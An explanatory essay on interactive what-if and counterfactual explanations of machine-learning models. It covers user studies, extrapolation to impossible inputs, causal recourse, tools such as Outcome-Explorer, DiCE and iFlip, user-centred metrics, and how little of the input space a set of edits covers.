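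Importance scores and single counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the control group on any of these. Röber and colleagues' conclusion that intervals are clearly superior to the other types of explanation goes beyond their evidence. They found no significant differences between the types. If one type does significantly better than the control and another narrowly misses significance, that doesn't show that the first is better than the second.

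They also treat the smaller errors in the first part as a sign of better understanding. A simpler possibility is that the intervals persuaded people to stay closer to the model's prediction, which was on the screen. People generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the model, so staying closer would have helped them even if they didn't understand it at all. The third part fits this reading, since the same group also chose the model more often. The most direct test of understanding asked people to predict the model's predictions, and the explanations made no significant difference on that test.

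Röber and colleagues' survey of research on single counterfactual explanations found that people consistently say these explanations help them, but only some experiments find that people perform better with them. Liu found the same gap between opinion and performance for edits.

Cheng's result, which comes from people who made their own changes, is the more encouraging one. But it doesn't establish that active editing teaches people more than reading does, because the two experiments differ in almost everything else too, including the complexity of the model, the questions and the time participants spent. To isolate the benefit of choosing the edits, researchers would have to show a second group a replay of the first group's edits and the model's responses, and then give both groups the same quiz.

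The quiz could also be closer to what people need to do. Researchers usually measure simulatability, which is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output on new inputs. Many of these studies have found no clear benefit from explanations. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) proposes two changes for models that classify text. Participants can edit a document and watch the prediction and explanation change. They are also asked to edit a document so that the model becomes less confident in its answer. To succeed, they need to know which changes matter and in which direction, so people who wrongly think they understand the model will quickly find out.

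## When the edited input could not exist, or other features would have changed too

Suppose a loan officer takes the application of a 20-year-old with one year of work experience, changes the experience to 30 years and sees the score rise. This shows how the model scores the edited application, but it can't show what more experience would do for this applicant, which the officer may have wanted to know. Nobody aged 20 has worked for 30 years, and by the time this applicant has, they will be 49, probably with a different income and different debts.

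Editing one fact in an applicant's record shows only what the model would output for the edited record. That output can mislead someone who wants to know what would happen to the applicant if the fact really changed, either because no person could match the edited record or because changing that fact would change others too.

### Predictions where the model has no data

A model produces an output for any record, even one unlike anything in its training data. For such a record it extrapolates, extending the patterns it has learned into a region where no data could have corrected them. Many applicants are 20 and many have worked for 30 years, so each value in the edited application is ordinary, but the combination is impossible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples, such as retired children and people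 who finished high school before they were born. Some edits contradict themselves. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives the example of changing a country's GDP per person while holding its GDP and its population fixed.

Suppose a random forest is trained on data in which 40% of young applicants with little experience repay their loans, and 80% of older applicants with long experience do. Age and experience rise together, so some trees separate the two groups by age and others by experience. Both kinds of tree give the same predictions for real applicants. But for the edited record, which combines a young age with long experience, the trees that use age predict 0.4 and those that use experience predict 0.8. If there are equal numbers of each, the forest averages them to 0.6, and the officer sees a response of +0.2. The forest could give this response even if experience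 made no difference to repayment among people of the same age.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, found this behaviour in trained forests. They generated 200 cases with two strongly correlated features and made the outcome depend only on the first. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on the first feature. In the empty regions, where one feature was high and the other low, the predictions changed with both. When they used 100 neural networks instead, the networks disagreed with one another much more in the empty regions than near the data, so a network's response there may depend largely on chance differences in training. With both kinds of model, the response curves of single records followed the true relationship reasonably well where there were data, but could differ greatly from it elsewhere.

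Summaries of a whole data set have the same weakness if they vary features independently. Partial dependence gives every applicant 30 years of experience, including the 20-year-olds. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data, so each record gets another record's value, and measures how much less accurate the predictions become. Hooker and Mentch note that if a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling one of them tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

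They measured the distortion in a larger simulation, where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five of the features had a weight of 1. When all ten were independent, every kind of model ranked them correctly. When two of the five were strongly correlated, forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models still ranked the features correctly, because the true relationship was linear and a linear model continues in a straight line beyond the data. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model, a very common combination.

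### Keeping edits close to the data

The obvious remedy is to permit only realistic edits. The permitted range for each feature then has to depend on the applicant's other features. For a 20-year-old, the range for experience might be zero to four years, but a slider that covers every value in the data would also allow 30. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing a response curve as a solid line only over the range that fits the rest of the record. They could calculate this range in their simulation because they knew how the features were related. With real data, someone has to estimate it, which is difficult when there are many features. A strict limit may also stop the officer from asking about people who are unusual but real, such as a 20-year-old with large savings.

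Another remedy is conditional sampling, in which a program draws feature values that plausibly occur together. If the officer sets experience to 30 years, the program might draw an age of around 50 and an income typical of that age. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) explains that plotting the average prediction in this way mixes a feature's own effect with the effects of everything correlated with it. Suppose a model uses experience but not age. Its average prediction still rises with age, because older applicants have more experience, and a user might accuse the model of age discrimination even though it doesn't use age. Conditional sampling also needs a second model of how the features vary together, and any errors in that model carry over into the explanation, as *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out.

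Apley proposes accumulated local effects (ALE), which still edits one feature at a time but keeps each edit small. For work experience, the procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the range into intervals, such as 0–5 years, 5–10 years and so on.
2. For each applicant in an interval, run the model with experience at the upper end and again at the lower end, and subtract.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
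4. Add up the averages, starting from the lowest interval.

If interval k runs from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ, its local effect is

Δₖ = average of f(xᵢ[j → zₖ]) − f(xᵢ[j → zₖ₋₁]) over the records in interval k

The height of the ALE curve at zₖ is Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ, shifted so that the curve averages zero over the data. ALE tests the 20-year-old with one year of experience at zero and five years, but never at 30. Each difference compares an applicant with a copy of that applicant, so it doesn't include the model's response to age. ALE also needs only two model runs per record, compared with ten for partial dependence on a ten-value grid.

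ALE describes a data set rather than a single applicant, so the loan officer can't use it to work out how one applicant's score would change between one year of experience and 30. The left end of the curve comes from people with little experience, who are mostly young, and the right end from people with a lot. Wide intervals can still produce unrealistic records, and narrow ones contain so few people that the averages become noisy. Borgonovo and colleagues list ALE among the methods that suffer from extrapolation, though they also say that its edited points always lie close to real ones. ALE seems to greatly reduce extrapolation without eliminating it.

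An analyst who only wants to rank features can avoid impossible records by training a new model without the feature, or with its values shuffled, and checking how much accuracy falls. Hooker and Mentch tried shuffling with a model that predicted hourly bicycle hire from 14 features. Temperature had looked important when they shuffled it and ran the original model, but it looked quite unimportant once they trained a new one, perhaps because other features carried much the same information. Retraining takes extra computation. It also shows how well a model could do without temperature, whereas a user who wants to explain the original model needs to know how much that model relies on it.

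### When an impossible input is a fair test

Using these remedies means assuming that a model's behaviour on impossible records is of little interest. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues instead that most uses of explainable AI aim to explain the model itself, so an explanation should credit only the features that the model uses. Varying features independently achieves this, while conditional sampling can credit an unused feature because it is correlated with a used one.

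The paper tests this on loan data from Lending Club. It ranks each applicant's features by two kinds of Shapley value, one that varies features independently and one that respects their correlations. It then replaces up to ten of the top-ranked features with their averages and measures the change in the predicted risk of default. The independent version gives significantly better results, which is good evidence for using its ranking to choose edits. But the test could hardly have favoured the other version, because replacing a feature with its average while leaving the rest alone is itself an independent edit. Such edits can also produce the sort of record that critics object to.

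*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same disagreement between two research groups. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend independent changes for almost all purposes, because the conditional approach confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, object that independent changes test the model at points where there is no data, and can give highly correlated features implausibly large attributions. When features are highly correlated, the two approaches often give drastically different measures of importance, according to *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025).

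Both sides have a point, because people use explanations for different things. A programmer looking for a bug wants to know what the code computes, and an impossible record may be the quickest way to find out. Such records also occur in live use, for instance when an applicant types 30 years instead of 3, so the bank should know how its model handles them. But an officer who wants to know how the model treats ordinary applicants shouldn't rely on a response like the forest's +0.2. The forest does respond that way, but no real applicant could get that increase by gaining experience at the age of 20. Artificial inputs pose a further problem with language models, which may detect that they are being tested.

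### When one change brings others with it

Sometimes the edited record is perfectly realistic and still doesn't show what would happen to the person. Suppose a model scores applicants by the formula

score = income/10 + savings/5

with both amounts in thousands of pounds, and the bank approves at 9.5 or above. An applicant with an income of 50 and savings of 15 scores 5 + 3 = 8.0. The officer raises the income to 60 and leaves the savings alone. The new score is 6 + 3 = 9.0, which is a refusal.

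But suppose this applicant's savings are always 0.3 times their income. After a real pay rise to 60, they would have savings of 18 and a score of 6 + 3.6 = 9.6, and the bank would approve. So the officer would be wrong to tell the applicant that a pay rise of £10,000 won't help, even though the model does reject an income of 60 when savings are left unchanged. The model would first approve at an income of 65 if savings stayed fixed, but at about 59.4 if they rose with income.

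Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a similar example to argue against treating counterfactual explanations as advice. Somebody earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. A search that changes one feature and holds the other fixed will recommend a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. If people save 30% of their salary, a salary of $85,000 will do. To work this out, they use a causal model, which consists of a graph showing which features affect which others and an equation for each effect. The calculation has three steps:

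1. Work out what is particular to this person. The equation predicts savings of 0.3 × $75,000 = $22,500, so they have $2,500 more than expected.
2. Set the salary to $85,000.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on salary, keeping the extra $2,500. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

The lender's total is then $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which just reaches the threshold.

Holding other features fixed can also make a change look better than it is. In another of their examples, a team chooses where to plant rice. A model might predict a better harvest at a higher elevation if the temperature is held constant. But if climbing 100 metres lowers the temperature by 1°C, the predicted harvest might not improve once that drop is included.

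Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, acting on an edit is sure to produce the edited record only if the changed features don't affect any others. In the bank's formula, the officer can safely edit savings alone if savings don't affect income. Raising savings from 15 to 22.5 then gives a score of 9.5 whether or not the officer uses the causal model.

The researchers also tried the method on German credit records. A classifier rated a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months as a risky customer. Under the older search, which held other features fixed, he would have had to wait six years to change that rating. With the causal model, he would only have had to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort. For 50 rejected people, the older search's changes required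 on average 39% more effort than the causal model's with one classifier and 65% more with another.

Those savings depend on the causal model being right. The researchers fitted its equations to the data and then assumed they were true when comparing the two approaches. If they are true, a search that uses them can't do worse than one that ignores them. The figures therefore show how much effort a correct causal model might save, but they don't show that anyone who followed the advice got a loan.

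Loftus and colleagues apply the same idea to response curves. For each value of the feature, a causal model computes how the other features would change, and the black box predicts from the updated record. They prove that ordinary response curves and partial dependence show only a feature's direct effect, which excludes any effect it has by changing other features.

The direct and total effects can point in opposite directions. In their example, parental income P affects school funding F, and both affect a graduate's starting salary S:

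F = 2P³ + noise

S = F − P² + noise

With funding held fixed, a higher parental income lowers the salary. If funding changes with parental income P, the average salary is 2P³ − P², which rises once P is above one third. A random forest trained to predict salary from the other two features predicted higher salaries as parental income rose with funding held fixed, although the true direct effect is negative. Parental income and funding rise together in the data, so the forest may have been unable to separate their effects, like the forest that mixed up age and experience. The ordinary response curve describes this forest correctly but shows the wrong direction for the real direct effect.

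### Outcome-Explorer

*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) builds causal edits into an interface for people with no training in machine learning. The interface shows the features as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects and a dial on each feature. In the paper's housing example, a neighbourhood's distance from the city affects how industrial it is, which affects its property tax, which affects house prices. When a user turns the dial for distance, the features that depend on it change too, and so does the predicted price.

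Users can also override the graph. If they set the property tax to 300, the arrows leading into it fade, and changing the level of industry no longer affects the tax. Clicking a cross next to the tax makes it depend on its causes again. Users can therefore use the same screen to ask about the model, by setting every feature by hand, or about the world, by letting a change to one feature affect the others that depend on it.

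Loftus and colleagues draw their curves by attaching a causal model to an existing black box, whereas in Outcome-Explorer the causal graph itself makes the predictions, using linear equations. A bank with a neural network therefore couldn't use Outcome-Explorer to explain that network. It would have to replace the network with a causal model, which Hoque and Mueller accept might be less accurate.

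In a user study of Outcome-Explorer, 18 people without expertise in machine learning each used two interfaces. One was a simplified Outcome-Explorer with only the graph, and the other had boxes for changing the inputs and two charts of SHAP attributions. Both used the same causal model to make predictions. Participants had to reach a target, such as lowering a predicted house price from $35,000 to $25,000, with as few and as small changes as possible.

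| Average per participant | SHAP charts | Outcome-Explorer | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to features that had no effect | 5.68 | 3.00 | Yes |
| All changes | 12.74 | 10.21 | No |
| Self-rated understanding (1–7) | 4.34 | 6.11 | Yes |
| Ease of use (1–7) | 5.08 | 5.96 | Yes |

Participants wasted fewer changes with Outcome-Explorer, but they did not reach the target in significantly fewer changes overall or in less time, and they did not trust the model more. The reduction in wasted changes is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because participants could see on the screen which features would have no effect. A feature has no effect if the user has fixed everything through which it acts, and Outcome-Explorer shows this with faded or missing arrows. The study can't show whether letting edits spread through the graph helped, because the interfaces also differed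 in whether people could see the graph.

The SHAP charts gave the ineffective features an importance of zero, but participants kept changing them, and some wondered whether they might indirectly affect other features. That is a reasonable question about houses, and it suggests that people use the tool to ask causal questions about the world, even though its charts describe only the model.

The full version of Outcome-Explorer also has a "realism meter", which rates an edited record on a scale from rare to common. Hoque and Mueller hid it during the study, so there is no evidence on whether it helps. Its formula is also flawed. The meter groups the data into clusters and reports the probability that a record belongs to one cluster rather than another. A record far from every cluster can still have a probability close to 1 of belonging to whichever cluster fits it best, so the meter might rate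 an impossible record as common. Measuring how many real records lie near the edited one would be safer.

### When the causal graph is wrong

When we make an ordinary edit, we assume that nothing else changes. When we use a causal model, we instead make assumptions about what else changes, and these can be wrong too. Suppose that in the bank's data, savings are always 0.3 times income. The data would look the same whether people save a fixed share of what they earn or income depends on savings, for example because the applicants live on their investments. The table gives the applicant's score under each assumption, starting from an income of 50 and savings of 15.

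| Change | Nothing else changes | Savings follow income | Income follows savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 50 to 60 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Savings from 15 to 18 | 8.6 | 8.6 | 9.6 |

The bank approves at 9.5, so "earn more" is good advice under one graph and "save more" under the other. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which graph is right.

In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) describe a mortgage applicant in this position. The data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and the smallest change that secures approval under each causal graph leads to a refusal under the other. They propose setting both features, which requires a slightly larger change but works under either graph. Setting both also works in the table above, where an applicant who reaches an income of 60 and savings of 18 scores 9.6 under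 either graph.

Often no feasible action works under every graph. In one of their simulations, with 20 features, the search found an action for 341 of 1,000 people when it had to succeed under all the candidate graphs, and 251 of those actions worked. When the researchers relaxed this requirement, 436 people got a recommendation, but only 184 of the recommendations worked. The success rate fell from 74% to 42%, and fewer people overall got a recommendation that worked.

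Even with the right graph, advice can fail because the equations may be wrong. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if changing one feature affects others, no amount of data can in general guarantee that a recommended action will work without the true equations. The paper also simulates loan applications with seven features, giving every method the correct graph. When the lender used a linear classifier, advice that wrongly assumed linear causal equations worked for only 19% of people, compared with 100% for advice based on the true equations. The advice based on linear equations worked for 80% of people when the lender used a neural network and for 94% when it used a random forest.

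Advice that asks for the smallest possible change is fragile because it only just reaches the threshold. The person with a salary of $85,000 reached the lender's $225,000 threshold exactly. If they saved 29% of their pay rise instead of 30%, the total would be $224,500 and the lender would refuse. With the linear classifier, two methods that allowed for uncertainty about the equations, and so left a margin, worked for everyone. Their recommendations required about 5% and 14% more change than those based on the true equations.

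When several graphs are plausible, Loftus and colleagues suggest drawing the curve under each and showing the range. If the curves agree, the user doesn't need to know which graph is right.

An officer with no causal model can simply edit savings as well as income. At an income of 60, the bank's model approves anyone with savings of at least 17.5, so the officer can tell the applicant that a £10,000 pay rise will be enough if they save at least £2,500 of it. This describes the model exactly, and the applicant is better placed than anyone using a causal graph to judge whether they would save the money.

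## Deciding which edits to try

The loan officer thought of editing savings because savings plainly go with income, but often nothing suggests the next edit. What-if tools will run any edit the user makes, but most don't propose one. A user with no hypothesis or procedure is left with untargeted exploration, which means moving one slider, looking at the score and then moving another.

Liu and colleagues interviewed 15 students before their main experiment. The students thought aloud over Zoom while judging defendants and biographies, with editing controls for one of the two tasks. Some used the controls only when prompted, while others played with them for so long that the sessions ran long. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do," and suggested adding examples. Another used the controls on the first few cases to see where the model's decision changed,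 and saw no need for them after that. Stopping then may have been reasonable, since the model was linear and had seven features.

The researchers then added a video demonstration and a counter showing in how many cases the participant had used the controls. The counter reminds people to make edits but doesn't help them choose which ones to try, and in the main experiment editing still didn't lead to better decisions.

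Microsoft's *Pattern 11G* (2021), a design guide for what-if explanations, lists among its common pitfalls that users can't tell what they can change or how to change it. It advises designers to let people change things they can realistically control, actions rather than failures to act, and the most recent event. This advice suits a tool that helps applicants get a different decision, but it would be bad for an auditor, who needs to edit things the applicant can't control, such as race.

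### Testing only what one already suspects

People who do have a hypothesis tend to test it in a way that can't prove it wrong. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sequences. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up in twos, tried sequences such as 8, 10, 12, and announced the wrong rule. The real rule was that the numbers had to increase, so trying 1, 2, 3 would have refuted their guess.

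*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018), a paper on rule-based models, calls this a positive test strategy. The paper distinguishes this strategy from confirmation bias, which protects beliefs a person already holds.

A loan officer can easily make the same mistake. Suppose the officer suspects that a model approves anyone with an income of at least £45,000. For an applicant with debts of £11,250, the officer tries incomes of £45,000, £50,000 and £60,000, and the model approves all three. But a model that requires income to be at least four times debt would do the same. The two rules agree at every possible income for this applicant, so changing income alone can't distinguish them. Raising income to £50,000 and debt to £15,000 would distinguish them in one run, because the applicant would be approved under the first rule and refused under the second.

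One easy way to choose an edit is to think of a rival to your current explanation and find an input for which the two imply different predictions. *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), a critique of chat interfaces for data analysis, similarly recommends displaying competing hypotheses so that users can easily look for evidence against their own.

There is little direct evidence on how often users of what-if tools make this mistake. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) tested counterfactual explanations in a game. It suggests that some low-scoring players may have looked only for evidence that supported a wrong first guess, but it did not test this. Comparing rival hypotheses helps only with explanations the user has already thought of.

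### The officer's ID in the Boston data

Wexler and colleagues describe a group of MIT students who found something they had not thought of while studying how fairly the Boston police stopped and frisked people. Using a public data set of more than 150,000 encounters from 2011 to 2015, the students trained a linear model to predict whether the police had searched or frisked the person. The inputs included the person's age, race, gender and criminal record, the date, time and place, and the officer involved.

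The students expected age, race and gender to matter. They loaded the model into the What-If Tool, picked encounters with scores close to 0.5, and edited them by hand. They also used the tool to find the most similar encounter that the model classified differently. For many encounters, this match differed only in the officer, date and time. Changing only the officer's ID often flipped the prediction. The students had not planned to analyze the officer's ID much, but they concluded that it was the most important input.

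The search has three steps:

1. Compare the selected record with every other record, one feature at a time. For a number, take the difference and divide it by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread. For a category, count 0 if the two records match. If they don't, count the probability that two records drawn at random would match.
2. Add up the results to get a distance for each record. Users can choose to combine them by squaring instead.
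3. Return the closest record that the model classifies differently.

Under the rule for categories, changing the officer adds very little distance. Suppose 1,000 officers made equally many stops, and 90% of the people they stopped were male. Two random records have the same officer with a probability of 0.001, and the same sex with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A different officer therefore adds 0.001 to the distance, while a different sex adds 0.82. If ages have a standard deviation of ten years, a different officer counts for about as much as a four-day difference in age. If changing either the officer or the person's sex would flip a prediction, this search will pick the officer.

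The case is therefore good evidence that the officer's ID affected the model's predictions, but weak evidence that the ID mattered more than race. The students had also picked encounters with scores near 0.5, where even a small change in score is enough to flip the prediction. A fairer comparison would change each feature separately in the same large sample of encounters and compare how much the scores changed. Even that would describe only the model, since officers have different duties and the model may have used the ID as a stand-in for something missing from the data.

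Still, the search led the students to a feature they weren't planning to examine, which untargeted exploration had not done. It also avoids impossible records because it returns real ones. But it can find only records that are in the data, and the closest one often differs in several ways at once, as it did for the census record with the capital gain.

### Computing the smallest edit that flips a prediction

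Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell construct a new input instead of looking for an existing one. Their method searches for the edited input x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score the user wants, so the first term is large when the edited input falls well short of it. The second term is the size of the edit, and λ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. They measure the size of an edit as

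d(x, x′) = sum over all features j of |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| ÷ MADⱼ

where MADⱼ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature j from its median. The program starts with a small λ and finds the best x′. If the score is still too far from y′, it raises λ and tries again.

In the bank example, the score is income/10 + savings/5 and the bank approves at 9.5. The applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 15, in thousands of pounds, and scores 8.0. Suppose the target y′ is 9.6, slightly above the threshold, and the MAD is 10 for both features. With λ = 1, the best edit raises savings to 21.75, which gives a score of 9.35 and a refusal. With λ = 10, it raises savings to 22.875, which gives a score of 9.575 and an approval. Both edits leave income unchanged because raising savings adds twice as much to the score as raising income by the same distance.

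Now suppose savings vary less among the bank's customers, with a MAD of 4. An extra £1,000 of savings then counts as a bigger change, and with λ = 10 the program recommends an income of 65.5 and leaves savings alone. The model and the applicant are the same as before, but the advice changes from "save £7,875 more" to "earn £15,500 more" because other people's savings vary less.

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026), a thesis on advice for people an algorithm has turned down, writes the problem without λ, as finding the lowest-cost change that flips the decision. This guarantees that any solution flips the decision, but it doesn't settle how to measure cost.

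These methods usually find the minimum by following the model's slopes, which requires more than black-box access. Without the slopes, a program has to estimate them from extra runs or use a cruder search. The search can also return impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience, unless someone adds rules against them.

### Several edits instead of one

A single edit can make it seem there is only one way to change the outcome. Beretta gives the example of a chef with no degree whose loan application fails. A program might suggest taking a job in business with a medium amount of capital, staying a chef with a lot of capital, or becoming a doctor with a medical degree and a medium amount of capital.

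DiCE, a program by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, produces sets like this. It looks for several edits at once, and its objective rewards them for flipping the prediction, for staying close to the original input and for differing from one another. For two edits that are a distance D apart, the reward for differing is

1 − 1/(1 + D)²

This is 0 if the edits are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3. Separating two nearly identical edits therefore increases the value much more than moving two already different edits further apart.

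In a varied set of edits, most are larger than they need to be, and the user has to compare them. The set can still leave out the edit the user would have chosen. In Beretta's example, the applicant tries changes by hand and finds another option, which is to keep the same capital, get a degree and work as a florist.

### Flipping a text

These formulas can't be applied directly to text, because a word can't be raised by 5%. MiCE, which Ross, Marasović and Peters published in 2021, uses a language model to write the edits. It first trains the language model to fill in blanks so that a text fits a given label. To edit a film review, it blanks out the words that most affect the classifier's prediction, has the language model fill in the blanks to fit the opposite label, and checks whether the prediction flips. It tries blanking out different shares of the text and keeps the smallest edit that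 flips the prediction.

Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, present a method called iFlip, which lets a language model rewrite the text more freely and try again when it fails:

1. The language model receives the text, its current label and a target label, and writes an edited version.
2. The classifier labels the edited version. If it gives the target label, the search stops.
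3. Otherwise, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that mattered most to it, or a written critique by the language model itself.

The table shows results for news articles that Llama 3.3 70B edited to try to change the topic a classifier assigned to them. A similarity of 1 would mean the edited article had the same meaning as the original.

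| Method | Share of articles flipped | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.416 | 0.707 |
| One attempt, with the important words listed | 0.526 | 0.694 |
| Repeated self-revision without outside feedback | 0.636 | 0.461 |
| iFlip with written critiques | 0.900 | 0.527 |
| iFlip with all three kinds of feedback | 0.975 | 0.460 |

Wang and colleagues report that, averaged over all their tests, iFlip raised the flip rate by 78.8% and lowered similarity by only 4.95%. Similarity fell much more for news articles, which makes those edits less useful as explanations. Changing two words shows what the classifier responds to, but rewriting half of a sports report as business news shows little more than that the classifier can tell sport from business.

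The feedback may also matter less than the method's name suggests. With a smaller language model, the three older methods flipped between 31% and 51% of news articles. iFlip flipped 74% with no feedback, 79% when the feedback pointed to random words and 80% when it pointed to the most important words according to SHAP. Most of the gain seems to come from trying again and stopping at the first success. Without the stopping rule, later rounds undid some of the flips.

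This takes many more runs than a single attempt, and the written critiques are especially slow. The search can also fail. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, iFlip changed between 44% and 83% of predictions, depending on the language model, the feedback and which sentence it edited. Three people rated edits to ten news articles and much preferred iFlip's to those of the two single-attempt methods. Three raters are too few to show much, and nobody tested whether the edits helped them understand the classifier.

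### The closest edit and the one people choose

Nearly all of these methods favor small edits, on the assumption that they are the most useful. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this with 20 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 20 rejected loan applications and, for each one, chose the more acceptable of two edits that would lead to approval. One edit was smaller by the standard measure, which divides each change by the feature's range and adds up the results. The other was smaller by a measure that gave extra weight to changes the researchers considered difficult.

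Participants chose the closest edit by the standard measure in 63.81% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers included only pairs on which their two measures disagreed. People would probably agree more often about a pair in which one edit was smaller by both measures, so the figure doesn't mean that distance is wrong about a third of the time in general. Weighting changes by how difficult the researchers thought they were predicted people's choices worse than using no weights. One participant, for instance, would rather move from a private-sector job to a government one than borrow less.

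In a second study, Choudhury and colleagues estimated separate weights for each of 41 people from 25 choices between pairs of edits. In a later session, participants chose the edit that fitted their own weights over the closest edit 80.2% of the time. They also had limits on which edits they would consider. One rejected any edit that required a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Personal weights help, but each user has to make 25 choices before getting a tailored answer.

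Participants in both studies were choosing advice to follow, and the best advice isn't necessarily the best explanation. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked about explanations more directly in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They had 167 people rate 85 edits for models of mushroom safety, obesity and heart disease on whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. They compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including the size of the edit and the number of features changed. Over all 85 edits, six of the seven had almost no correlation with the combined rating. The seventh, which measures how clearly the edited case belongs to its new class, had a correlation of 0.31.

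The results also differed between topics. A measure of how unrelated the changed features are correlated negatively with satisfaction for mushrooms and positively with several ratings for obesity. For heart disease, nothing correlated significantly. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred smaller edits for mushrooms, because edit size correlated negatively with the ratings. But their scale ran from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", so unless they reversed it before the analysis, people preferred larger edits. With 25 to 30 edits per topic, the study could reliably detect only strong relationships. Still, it doesn't support the idea that one measure of distance can be used to pick the best explanation for every model.

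### Effects that flip nothing

A search for flips misses every change in the model's output that doesn't cross the threshold, such as the +0.09 that the loan officer got by adding £10,000 of income.

This is a serious weakness when the aim is to find discrimination. Suppose a model takes 0.03 off every woman's score. If women's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, changing only the applicant's sex flips the decision for about 3% of them, so the search will never return that edit for the other 97%. Even for the 3%, it may return a different edit that ranks as smaller. An analyst who instead changes the sex in every record and averages the changes in score will find the 0.03 penalty.

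Users can also look at how much the score responds to each feature before deciding what to edit. Beretta's thesis describes the Feature Space Navigator, which shows each feature as a slider and colours it according to the score the model would give at each position. Each slider works like a small response curve, so gradual effects are visible. With 20 features and ten values each, the display takes 200 model runs, which the program repeats whenever the user moves a slider.

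In one of Beretta's examples, an applicant whom a model rates as a bad credit risk first asks for a smaller loan. The score improves slightly, but the decision stays the same. The applicant then shortens the repayment period, and the model changes its rating. The applicant judges which changes are acceptable, without using a distance formula.

The colours show only what happens if the user changes one feature next. For the applicant who needed both a higher income and a lower debt, every slider would be a single colour, so the user couldn't tell from the colours where to start. Once the user had moved the income slider far enough, the debt slider would show where approval begins. Beretta acknowledges that exploring many features this way could become tiring or confusing, and hasn't yet tested the tool with users.

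### Asking in plain language

Business software offers less help. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications*, Gathani, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried six what-if scenarios in four products. Excel, Tableau and Power BI gave no guidance on which question to ask next. Salesforce's Einstein Discovery suggested improvements but did not lead the user through a sequence of questions.

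They also tested whether language models could build a what-if interface from a question in ordinary English, such as what would happen if customers in France who are likely to leave were more satisfied. They wrote 405 questions and tried three language models on a selection of them. Depending on the model, between 17% and 45% of attempts produced no working interface. The interfaces that worked often answered a different question. In the worst results, 77.5% of the interfaces misstated or left out the question's objective, and 58.2% did the same with its constraints. An interface that ignores "in France" still has working sliders and charts, so the user has no obvious reason to doubt it.

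Gathani and colleagues therefore had the language model first write a short specification of the objective, the constraints and the part of the data to use. A separate program then turned this into an interface. About 52% of the specifications were correct at first, and 80% after repairs aimed at common types of error. A person can check for the remaining errors much more easily in a specification than in code.

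Plain language makes it easier to ask a question, but the user still has to think of one. The participant who understood the controls but didn't know what to do with them would have had the same trouble with an empty text box. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) describes a program that adds short suggestions to an existing interface when the user is unsure how to proceed. Its example is TensorFlow Playground, a website for building small neural networks, where a user may build a first network without using many of the controls. A what-if tool could similarly point out features the user hasn't edited yet.

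## What a set of edits leaves unexamined

Suppose the loan officer has edited every feature in several applications, and every response looked sensible. The model may still have a fault that appears only on inputs nobody tried. How much the officer can conclude from the edits depends on coverage, which is the share of the relevant possible inputs about which the edits give evidence.

### Counting the inputs

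The admissions model that Cheng and colleagues tested had fifteen attributes. If each could take five values, there would be 5¹⁵, or about 30.5 billion, possible applicants. A program that ran the model 1,000 times a second would need almost a year to try them all.

From one base input, each of the 15 features can change to four other values, so there are 15 × 4 = 60 single-feature edits. There are 105 pairs of features and 4 × 4 = 16 ways to change both features in a pair, for a total of 1,680 two-feature edits.

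| Features changed | Number of edited inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 |
| 2 | 1,680 |
| 3 | 29,120 |
| 12 | 7.6 billion |

Someone who patiently made every one-feature and two-feature edit would have seen about one possible input in 17.5 million.

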